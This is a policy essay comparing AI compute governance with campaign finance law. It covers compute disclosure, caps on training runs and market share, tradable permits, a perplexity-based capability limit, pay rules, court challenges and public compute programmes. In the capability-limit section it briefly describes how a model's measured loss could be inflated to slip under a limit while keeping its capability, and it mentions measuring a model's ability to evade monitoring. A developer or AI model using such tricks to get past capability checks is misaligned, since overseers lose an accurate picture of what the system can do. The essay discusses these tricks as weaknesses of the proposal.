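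Companies would worry about what competitors could learn. A sudden jump in rented compute might reveal a large training run months before the model's release, and the amount used for inference might show how quickly a product was growing. Delaying publication and rounding the numbers would reduce this problem without making the report useless. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 changes a total by at most 50,000, or about 4% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Outside estimates are far less precise. The top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is about two and a half times the bottom.

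Competitors may already know more than the public does. For example, OpenAI's memo to its investors included an estimate of Anthropic's capacity. A company that claimed its total was a trade secret would need to explain what harm a rounded, delayed figure could do. xAI's general claims about its training data weren't enough to persuade Judge Bernal.

The case for secrecy is stronger for prices. The pricing terms that Goodman wants companies to disclose would help show whether a cloud company favours its own AI laboratory. But in a market with few sellers, published prices can help the sellers avoid competing. Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual concrete makers' prices in 1993, hoping to encourage competition, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The regulator could check the exact prices for unfair treatment and publish only its conclusions.

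Disclosing some details could help a spy or saboteur. Publishing a data centre's city or county would reveal little, since large data centres are hard to hide, but listing which buildings held the newest chips or an unreleased model would be more dangerous. The regulator's database would also be an attractive target because it would hold every large company's details in one place. Companies therefore shouldn't have to report anything about a model's design or algorithms, which the regulator doesn't need in order to measure concentration.

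### Who would use the report?

Federal law (*52 U.S.C. § 30111*) forbids using donors' names from FEC reports to ask for contributions or for commercial purposes, with narrow exceptions. That protects donors from unwanted sales calls. A similar ban wouldn't protect AI companies, because no one could prove that a competitor had acted on what it read in a report. The regulator would have to assume that competitors would use everything it published.

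Candidates want to find something embarrassing in their opponents' campaign finance reports before election day, and voters can act on it when they vote. Compute reports would have fewer readers and no equivalent of election day, so their effect would depend more on whether someone with the power to act read them. The most obvious reader is a competition agency. If Microsoft wanted to buy a larger stake in an AI developer, the agency could immediately see how much of the developer's compute already came from Microsoft and how that share had changed.

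Business customers might also find the reports useful. A hospital that buys AI models from two developers may think it is protected if one of them fails. If the reports showed that both developers rented most of their compute from the same cloud company, the hospital would know that a single dispute or breakdown could cut off both.

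## Could the law cap what one AI developer holds or uses?

Congress could probably cap the compute that one company holds or uses, because American courts usually defer to economic regulation. Deciding what the cap should achieve is harder, because a limit meant to make AI safe can still leave one company with most of the world's chips, and spreading the chips among more companies can leave them all free to build dangerous systems.

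| Design | What it limits | Main purpose | How officials would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per training run | Operations used to train one model | Safety | Developers' records and monitoring of large clusters |
| Ceiling per actor | Operations in a given period, or chips held | Safety | A chip registry and counters built into chips |
| Maximum share | One company's percentage of the total | Dispersal of power | Chip sales records and company reports |
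| Tradable permits | Compute used for inference | Efficiency and access for small firms | Yearly accounts, with penalties |
| International limit | Training runs or chips in every member country | Safety | Inspectors and chip tracking |
| Capability ceiling | How able a model may be | Human control | Tests of the model |

### Ceilings on training runs

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP and stop any AI system from running at more than 10^20 operations a second. Chipmakers would build controls into their hardware to enforce both limits. His aim is to prevent AI that people can't control, and the training limit would do little to reduce the largest companies' share of compute. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about

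1.74 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

At that rate, OpenAI could complete a 10^27 run every 17 days, or more than twenty a year, without breaking the limit.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could hardly break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. But inspectors would have to find clusters that fit in a single room, and the treaty would end frontier development rather than spread it among developers.

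### Would a cap slow the discovery of better methods?

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on compute, so some supporters of caps hope that a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a July 2025 study by a MIRI researcher, suggests that the slowdown would be small.

The study lists 36 innovations used to pretrain two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the operations behind every experiment in the original paper and records the speed of the hardware. It then counts how many of the papers would have stayed within a given cap. About half would have done so even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or own more than eight H100 GPUs.

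Many important ideas took little computation to test. The original paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only short tests. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among machines, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware, but not one on operations, would have blocked it.

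The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The papers leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones, but researchers who knew they had a limit would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. The study also omits reinforcement learning and anything the leading closed laboratories kept secret. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s or 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

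A cap on each actor would be hard to enforce. One version in the study gives each actor a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, roughly what one H100 can do running all month. The government could hand out the budget through a central cloud service, or chipmakers could add a counter that stops the chip when the budget runs out. A cap enforced in hardware would need a register of chips and a way to verify where each one is.

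The result is encouraging for dispersal. If half of these ideas needed no more than eight good chips, a university can still make discoveries even when a few companies own most of the compute. But Bornstein and Bedi point out that once researchers publish an idea, the largest companies adopt it at a scale nobody else can match.

### A maximum share for each company

People sometimes describe a "compute quota" as a copy of American caps on radio spectrum, the airwaves that mobile phone companies need. It isn't clear who first proposed one. Salmon's plan for a compute market borrows from spectrum auctions rather than the caps.

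The spectrum cap is a useful precedent. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that no company could hold more than 45 of the 180 megahertz then available for mobile service in any area, or 25%. If a company owned 20% or more of another, the other company's spectrum counted towards its total. The FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, and abolished it at the start of 2003. Since then it has judged deals one at a time, looking more closely when a buyer would hold over about a third of the suitable spectrum.

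While the cap applied, new companies entered and prices fell, but the government was also releasing a lot of new spectrum, so the cap doesn't account for all of the change. After it ended, the six national carriers merged into three. Companies argued that they needed more spectrum to carry data, and officials approved each merger separately. In an auction that ended in 2017, the FCC returned to a milder form of the cap, reserving some of the most useful frequencies for companies that held few of them. T-Mobile, then a smaller rival of Verizon and AT&T, won 45% of the spectrum sold.

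The spectrum cap was easy to run for two reasons. The FCC issues the licences, so it knows who holds what, and the amount of spectrum is nearly fixed, so a company that holds more leaves less for others. Chipmakers, by contrast, can make more chips, so a company that buys a million of them may be adding to the world's supply rather than taking from its rivals.

Applied to the five leading developers' estimated use in December 2025, a 25% cap would bind OpenAI, with 28.4%, and Google DeepMind, with 25.8%. Cutting each to a quarter of the present total would not be enough, because the cuts would shrink the total. If the other three kept their 2,801,000 H100-equivalents, the most that each of the top two could use, x, would satisfy

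x = 0.25 × (2x + 2,801,000), so x = 1,400,500.

OpenAI would have to give up 20% of its compute and Google DeepMind 12%. If the other three companies took over the surplus chips instead, total compute would stay the same, and OpenAI would give up 12% and Google DeepMind 3%. Either way, the HHI for the five would fall only from 2,220 to between about 2,130 and 2,150, because the lowest possible score for five companies, reached when all are equal, is 2,000.

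Small errors in the estimates could change which developers the cap covers. If Google DeepMind's true figure were 5% below the median estimate, the cap would not apply to it. Anthropic's deal to rent 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX would bring Anthropic to 24.3%, just under the limit.

A percentage cap can also force companies to shrink when a competitor leaves the market. Suppose SpaceXAI closed and nobody took its chips. Under a 25% cap, the four remaining companies would all have to be the same size, so three of them would have to shrink to Meta's 996,000, and OpenAI would lose 43% of its compute. A workable rule would have to exempt companies from cuts they did nothing to cause, or apply only to new purchases.

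A cap on ownership would barely affect OpenAI, which owns almost none of its chips. If the cap were 25% of the world's compute, only Google would be near it. At 20%, Google would have to give up about a million H100-equivalents, but it could sell them to an investment fund and rent them back. OpenAI might even benefit if it rented them before Google did. A cap on use would prevent companies from avoiding the limit by renting, but if the market were defined as all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, OpenAI's share would be 11% and a 25% cap would restrict no one.

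A rule like the FCC's on part-owners would deal with some of this. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so under a 20% threshold, everything OpenAI used would also have counted towards Microsoft's total.

### Tradable permits

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's energy use and help small companies and academics, so their scheme covers only inference for consumers. They think a cap on all compute would be harsh and damage research. Each year, companies above a certain size would receive free permits, which they could use, save or sell. A company that used more than its permits allowed would pay heavy penalties.

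Their argument that companies would use less compute rests on a small mathematical model. Let x be the number of FLOPs a company uses in a year. More FLOPs make its models perform better, but each adds less than the last, so the model writes the remaining errors as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Electricity, cooling and other costs come to a for each FLOP. Without permits, the company chooses x to make

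−1/x^k − ax

as large as possible. It keeps adding FLOPs until the next one reduces errors by exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With permits, a company that is allowed F FLOPs can sell y of them at a price of b each, or buy more, in which case y is negative. It now maximises

−1/x^k − ax + by, as long as x + y is no more than F.

Every FLOP the company uses is now one that it can't sell. The true cost of a FLOP therefore rises from a to a + b, and the best choice becomes

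x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Use always falls if permits have a price. For example, if k = 1 and a and b are both 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1, or by 29%. A company with permits for 10 units sells the 2.9 permits it doesn't need and ends up better off than without the scheme.

But the company's own allowance, F, doesn't appear in the formula for x, so the number of permits it receives affects its profits but not how much compute it uses. Only the permit price affects use, and the model takes that price as given. Suppose every company is identical and receives permits for 10 units. They all want to sell 2.9 and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they go back to using 10. To cut average use to 7.1, the government would have to issue permits for only 7.1 units per company. In this example, a company needs permits for at least 8.3 to break even, so the average company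 would lose. Some efficient companies could still gain, but only because others bought their spare permits. A tax of 0.01 on each FLOP would reduce use by the same amount and raise revenue.

The scheme's way of allocating permits may also favour the largest companies. Each company's allowance depends on how many FLOPs it has used, multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per FLOP. Using more this year would therefore bring more permits later, which weakens the incentive to cut back. If two companies each use 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 90% of average electricity use per FLOP, the permits cover 90 units for a company of average efficiency but 112.5 for one that needs 20% less electricity. The hyperscalers are likely to be more efficient than average because they have the newest chips and purpose-built data centres. A start-up with a clever small model would benefit only if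 its hardware was also efficient.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest that officials could adjust each company's allowance, for instance to penalise monopolistic behaviour. Such adjustments would disperse resources more than trading would, but they would also give companies another decision to lobby over.

### A limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting what AI can do instead of what goes into it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their principle that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a second principle that developers should have to show that safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. The limits are meant to keep people in control and could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*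 treats competition between companies as a protection against concentrated power, not something to restrict.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, taken from a paper by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use it to compare their models. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next in text it hadn't seen. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, so a model that always gave the right token a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity.

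When a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's FLOP count falls but its perplexity doesn't change, so perplexity captures capability that a compute ceiling misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. METR tests AI models and has studied how quickly the laboratories are improving.

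Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

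OpenAI's own graph supports him. Mowshowitz notes that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their model's loss look worse while giving up almost no capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would score worse on ordinary text. If its loss were 20 instead of 1.5 on one token in every 200, its average loss would rise from 1.5 to about 1.59 and its perplexity from 4.5 to 4.9. It could still write software or design a virus. An auditor could catch that trick by leaving out words with a Z, but there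 are many other tricks.

His third objection is that he expects a limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model goals they didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

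By one rough estimate, a perplexity limit would halve the speed of progress, which is a large effect for one rule. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier normally gained 10 points a year, the limit would leave a gain of about 5. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and companies that could improve only through later training would presumably put more effort into it.

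Larsen and colleagues still think that a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing AI down, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. Pachocki also wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

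The larger weakness is enforcement. OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or any penalty, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

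Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break American antitrust law, which generally forbids them to restrict output together. Kaplan describes limits that each company would adopt individually. This reduces the legal risk but may not remove it if the companies all adopt the same limits after public discussion. Congress could solve this by setting the limit itself or by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

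Under a capability ceiling, other companies could catch up once the leader stopped at the limit, and several might offer models of about the same ability. But the leader could use its spare chips to serve more customers at lower prices. It could also keep a stronger model for its own researchers unless the limit covered unreleased models. OpenAI's graph already includes an internal model with a lower perplexity than its latest public one.

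### Limits on hiring and pay

A cap on chips would not stop the richest developers from hiring the best researchers. The most direct remedy would be a limit on pay, such as the caps on team payrolls in American football and basketball. Players' unions negotiate those caps with the leagues, which shields the caps from antitrust law. AI companies have no such arrangement, and an agreement between them to hold down salaries would be illegal. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies for promising not to recruit each other's staff, and in 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement between four of the companies and their engineers.

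A government could cap pay by law, but the record isn't encouraging. From 2014 the European Union limited bankers' bonuses to the size of their salaries, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Banks responded by raising salaries, and Britain abolished the cap in 2023. An AI company could get around a cap by offering shares, or a guaranteed supply of chips for a researcher's own projects. If pay were equal everywhere, researchers would give more weight to access to compute when choosing a job, and the largest companies would still have the advantage.

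Rules against non-compete clauses look more promising. These clauses stop employees from joining or founding a rival for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since the nineteenth century, which helps explain how OpenAI's former employees could found Anthropic. A 2009 study by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that after Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, inventors' job mobility there fell by about 8% compared with other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. A ban makes it easier for researchers to leave a large company, but it also helps large companies hire researchers away from small ones.

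Merger review can cover deals in which one company hires another's whole team. American law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares or assets. A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, for staff and a non-exclusive licence, generally counts as neither, and Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI carried no votes. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that it could investigate the Inflection deal as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and was not a strong competitor. American agencies can investigate such deals without a notification, but by then the staff may already have moved.

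A simple rule would require notice to officials whenever a large developer hired, say, more than a quarter of a smaller company's researchers within six months and also paid the company for a licence or shares. Officials would review the transaction without telling anyone where to work. Blocking such deals too readily could hurt start-ups, though, because investors are more willing to fund a risky company if a larger one may rescue it.

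### Would a compute cap survive in court?

Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has upheld economic regulation if a legislature could have had any reasonable basis for it. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, even though the law might have been needless and wasteful. The government didn't have to prove that the law worked. But a limit on campaign spending needs a compelling reason and must be closely tailored to it, because *Buckley* treated spending as a means of speech.

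Developers would argue that compute is a means of speech too. Their best precedent may be a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers paid the tax in 1974. The Court ruled against it because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large newspapers. A compute cap that applied only to companies making chatbots would have a similar problem. A cap on all AI chips, including those used to recommend products or design drugs, would look more like ordinary economic regulation.

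The government could also cite good precedents. In a 1945 antitrust case against the Associated Press, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect news companies that combine to keep others from publishing. In cable television cases in the 1990s, it accepted that the government has a strong interest in fair competition and in the public's access to information from many sources.

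But a cap on a speech business can still fail for lack of evidence. Congress told the FCC in 1992 to limit how many subscribers one cable company could reach, and the FCC chose 30% of the national total. A federal appeals court upheld the law but rejected the 30% figure in 2001, because the FCC hadn't shown that larger companies would do the harm it feared. The FCC set the same limit again, and the court rejected it in 2009. A regulator that capped one developer's share of compute at 25% because it was a round number could lose the same way if a court applied this test.

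The stated purpose of a cap would matter as much as its size. If Congress said it was capping compute to keep any company from having too much influence on public debate, it would be giving the reason *Buckley* rejected. The Court repeated the point in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), saying that a state may not interfere with private companies' speech to create what it considers a better balance of views. A cap meant to prevent monopoly or dangerous accidents would be easier to defend in court.

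Claims that code is speech could strengthen the developers' case, though probably not enough to make a hardware cap unlawful. In 2000 and 2001, two federal appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects computer code because programmers use it to express ideas. They also held that the government may regulate what code does when it runs, under a more lenient test than the one for restrictions on ideas. By this reasoning, it would be hard to defend a law against publishing a training method, but much easier to defend a limit on the number of chips that run it. A ceiling on perplexity falls in between, because it restricts how well a model may handle language, which is close to restricting what the model can express.

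Some states have tried to settle the question in advance. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in April 2025, the state may restrict people's lawful use of their computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is nearly the test for limits on speech. A company could use the law to challenge a compute cap set by Montana or one of its towns. The law doesn't bind Congress, whose laws override a state's, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. If many states passed such laws, they could still block state caps and give federal judges some evidence that Americans regard computing as a basic liberty. Montana's voters have since taken nearly the opposite view of corporate political spending by approving Initiative 194.

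### Innovation and national security

Opponents say that caps would slow innovation. In discussing this objection, Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that regulation reduced American economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. That figure covers rules of every kind, so it is weak evidence about a rule that affects only a few companies. A better version of the objection is that the largest developers may be using their compute well, and a cap would give some of it to companies that would use it badly.

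How much this would cost depends on the design. In the 25% example, OpenAI would lose at most 20% of its compute. If its compute quadruples every year, it would recover in

log(1,743,000 / 1,400,500) / log 4 ≈ 0.16 years,

or about two months. After that, the cap would hold its growth to the pace of its competitors, which could cost it much more over several years. A fixed ceiling such as MIRI's would cost more still, since no company could ever pass it.

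Supporters of caps often reply that scarcity encourages better methods, and Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as an example. American export controls kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers, who had to find more efficient designs, and DeepSeek then matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. The example is weaker than it looks, because the reported cost left out earlier work and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Still, it suggests that a developer can compete using much less hardware than its largest rivals have.

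The national security objection is that a country that limits its own developers may lose to one that doesn't. If the most powerful systems need enormous amounts of compute, the United States might want at least one company to have as much as possible. Export controls may not delay rivals long enough for the United States to limit its own developers, since the July 2025 study concludes that rival countries probably already have enough hardware to keep discovering better algorithms.

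This is a strong argument against a low ceiling that only one country adopts, which is why the strictest proposals depend on a treaty. It is much weaker against a maximum share, because that would move compute from one American company to another and leave the national total about the same, far above China's. A government that needed a very large training run for defence could also exempt it, or have several companies pool their chips under public supervision.

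Spreading chips among companies could make a country more secure, because one theft, strike or bankruptcy would do less damage. But each extra developer is another target for spies, so a share cap that created two more leading developers would need strict security rules for all of them.

The present US government has instead chosen a voluntary approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

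## Could public funding spread AI resources as it spreads campaign money?

Public funding can make a poorly financed candidate competitive, because a city election costs a few million dollars and a government can pay most of that. Public compute can't yet do the same for a rival to the largest AI developers. OpenAI spends more than forty times as much on compute in a year as the European Union's main supercomputing programme. Current public budgets can pay for academic research, specialised models and independent testing. A government that used all its chips for one project could perhaps train one large model.

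### Presidential grants

The federal government has offered public money to presidential candidates since the 1976 election. All of it comes from taxpayers who tick a box on their tax returns, according to the FEC's *Public funding of presidential elections*. Ticking the box sends $3 to the fund and doesn't change what the taxpayer owes.

To qualify for public matching funds, a candidate for a party's presidential nomination must raise more than $5,000 in each of 20 states, counting no more than $250 from any one person. The government matches the first $250 of each individual's contributions, dollar for dollar. In return, the candidate accepts the conditions in the FEC's *Establishing eligibility to receive presidential primary matching fund payments*, including a limit on total primary spending of $10 million, adjusted for inflation, a separate spending limit in each state, and a limit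 of $50,000 on the candidate's own money. A major party's nominee can then take a public grant for the general election but must give up nearly all private contributions.

For two decades almost every presidential candidate accepted public funding. Democracy 21's *Fact Sheet on the Presidential Public Financing System*, from a group that supports public funding, lists only four Republicans and no Democrats who declined primary money between 1976 and 1996. But private fundraising grew much faster than the spending limits. George W. Bush declined primary money in 2000 and 2004, and John Kerry declined it in 2004. In 2008 Barack Obama became the first major-party nominee to refuse the $84.1 million general election grant. He raised about $150 million in September alone. His opponent, John McCain, took the grant and accepted its spending limit. No major-party nominee has taken the grant since.

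The Congressional Research Service's *Public Financing of Presidential Campaigns* (2014) reports general agreement that the system would need larger payments and higher spending limits to survive, but Congress hasn't provided either. A voluntary spending limit works only while the grant is worth more to candidates than the money they give up.

### What Arizona tried

Arizona tried to protect publicly funded candidates from richer opponents. It gave each one an initial grant, then added money if a privately funded opponent spent more than that amount. For each further dollar the opponent spent, the state paid the publicly funded candidate about 94 cents, until the candidate's public funding reached three times the initial grant. Spending by independent groups supporting the opponent also triggered payments.

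In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down these extra payments by 5 to 4. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that they penalised candidates for speaking, since each extra dollar spent by a candidate with three publicly funded opponents would bring those opponents nearly $3 in total from the state. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that the law restricted nobody's speech and paid for more of it. States may still give fixed grants or match small donations, but may not increase a candidate's public money because an opponent has spent more.

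### New York's matching funds

New York City pays candidates according to how many residents support them. NYC Campaign Finance Board's *2029 Citywide Elections* sets out the current rules. For candidates for mayor, the city adds $8 for every $1 a resident gives, up to the first $250. A gift of $100 therefore brings the candidate

$100 + 8 × $100 = $900.

A $250 donation brings the campaign $2,250 once the city has matched it. A donation of the legal maximum, $2,500, brings $4,500, because the city matches only the first $250. The match therefore reduces the ratio between the two donations from ten to one to two to one.

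To qualify, a candidate for mayor must raise $250,000 in matchable gifts from at least 1,000 contributors and have an opponent on the ballot. The candidate must also accept a spending limit of $9,376,000 in each of the primary and general elections. The city pays up to $8,334,222 per election, and a candidate needs $1,041,778 in matchable gifts to receive that maximum. Together, these amounts equal the spending limit, so about 4,200 people giving $250 each could, with the city's match, fund a campaign at that level.

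New York also lets participants spend more against rich opponents, but doesn't give them extra money to do it. If a candidate outside the programme raises or spends more than half the spending limit, the limit for participants rises by 50%. If that candidate raises or spends more than three times the limit, participants no longer have a limit.

In New York City's 2025 mayoral election, Zohran Mamdani received $12.8 million in public funds on top of about $4 million in private money. Andrew Cuomo raised more privately, about $5.4 million, but received only $7.1 million from the city. The NYC Campaign Finance Board (2025) reports that 94% of Mamdani's individual donors gave $250 or less, compared with 58% of Cuomo's. Mamdani won, though he may have had so many small donors because he was already popular.

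The programme doesn't limit spending by outside groups. They spent a record $83 million on the city's 2025 elections, according to the NYC Campaign Finance Board (2026), almost exactly as much as the city paid all the candidates. Of the outside money spent supporting candidates, 84% was spent on those who lost.

### Seattle's vouchers

Matching still requires donors to have some money to give. Seattle has avoided this requirement since 2017 by sending every registered voter four $25 vouchers in each city election. Other residents who may legally donate can apply for them. Candidates qualify by collecting small donations and signatures, and they accept limits on donations and total fundraising. A voter can give all four vouchers to one candidate or divide them, and the city uses a property tax to pay the campaigns that receive them.

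In 2025 about 46,000 people returned vouchers, roughly 9% of those who received them. The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report* says that the city paid candidates $3.7 million and spent another $1.9 million on mailing, staff and other running costs, or 52 cents for every dollar that reached a campaign. The scheme depends on most people not taking part, because the vouchers had a face value of about $52 million and the city had set aside $9 million. Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* points out that the limits on candidates' fundraising would also have stopped them from accepting all the vouchers.

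### Who gives, runs and wins

Seattle's democracy vouchers increased the number of donors per race by 350%, total donations by 53% and the number of candidates by 86%, while incumbents did much worse. These are Griffith and Noonen's final estimates, reported in the University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022). Their paper, *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, compared Seattle's council races in 2017 and 2019 with those in other cities in Washington and California.

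The total includes vouchers, so its growth shows that the vouchers didn't simply replace private gifts. The finding about incumbents is less certain because Seattle had only nine council races in those two elections. The city also cut its limit on private gifts from $700 to $500 in 2017, which probably explains part of the shift towards small donors.

Researchers disagree about whether the new donors are more like the rest of the city. *Diversifying the Donor Pool* (McCabe and Heerwig, 2019) found that voucher users in 2017 were less likely to have high incomes than cash donors, although donors as a whole still didn't resemble the electorate. *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors* (Yorgason, 2024) followed 146,626 people who stayed registered in Seattle from 2005 to 2021 and found that vouchers raised participation most among white, wealthy, older and politically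 active residents. For every 100 new donors in the second-lowest tenth by income, there were 117 in the second-highest tenth.

Both findings can be true. Yorgason suggests that poorer people who already donated switched from cash to vouchers, while richer donors kept giving cash. Voucher users would then look poorer than cash donors even if the scheme brought in more rich people than poor ones. Her main sample excludes newcomers and anyone too young to vote in 2005, so it may miss some people vouchers reached. Papich (2024) estimates in *Do Democracy Vouchers help democracy?* that the scheme raised turnout by 4.9 percentage points, a benefit that a study of donors alone would not measure.

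Some evidence from New York suggests that matching funds widen the spread of donors. The Brennan Center and the Campaign Finance Institute reported in 2012 that nearly 90% of New York City's small census areas had at least one small donor to a city council candidate in 2009. The figure was about 30% for state assembly candidates, who had no matching funds. The two kinds of election differ in other ways, so matching may not account for the whole gap.

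Vouchers have also paid for winning campaigns. *2025 Election Report* (Barnett, Grow and colleagues, 2026) records that Katie Wilson got $795,925 of her $1,024,960 from vouchers when she ran for mayor of Seattle in 2025. She beat the incumbent, who had raised slightly more, by 2,011 votes. In a council race the same year, an incumbent who didn't use vouchers raised $620,969 from 1,975 contributors. Her opponent raised $581,766 from 6,497 contributors and won with 63% of the vote. Yorgason found that candidates still resembled earlier ones in age, sex, race and income.

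More equal funding doesn't always lead to better representation. In *Public Money Talks Too* (2022), the political scientists Mitchell Kilborn and Arjun Vishwanath studied state legislators in Arizona, Connecticut and Maine, where candidates can run almost entirely on public grants. They found that legislators who relied only on public money were more extreme than others and further from the views of their districts. A candidate in these states can qualify with a fairly small number of tiny donations, which a committed group of activists can supply, and then doesn't need to please moderate donors. The result may not apply to New York or Seattle, where candidates have to keep finding supporters to get more money.

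### Public compute in late 2026

The United States, Britain and the European Union all give researchers free or cheap access to AI chips. California has a law for a similar programme but hasn't yet built anything.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Who allocates them | Who has received them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years proposed; far less provided | None of its own | National Science Foundation and partner agencies | More than 400 research teams by autumn 2025 |
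| CalCompute (California) | None in the law that created it | None | Not yet decided | Nobody |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | About £300 million for the first two machines | 5,448 from Nvidia and 1,024 from Intel at launch | UK Research and Innovation, and the government | Universities, small companies, AI Security Institute |
| EuroHPC (EU) | About €7 billion, 2021–2027 | About 24,000 in its largest machine | EuroHPC and the countries that host the machines | Researchers, start-ups, public bodies |

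The US programme has run as a pilot since January 2024. A federal task force had proposed the $2.6 billion budget a year earlier. The pilot gives researchers time on existing government supercomputers, along with services that companies donate. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and other support, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers submit proposals, and officials and expert reviewers choose among them.

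California's SB 53 calls for a 14-member group of academics, union representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The group must report by January 1, 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Britain's main public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. The government wants to expand its AI research computing twentyfold by 2030. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has priority access to public compute.

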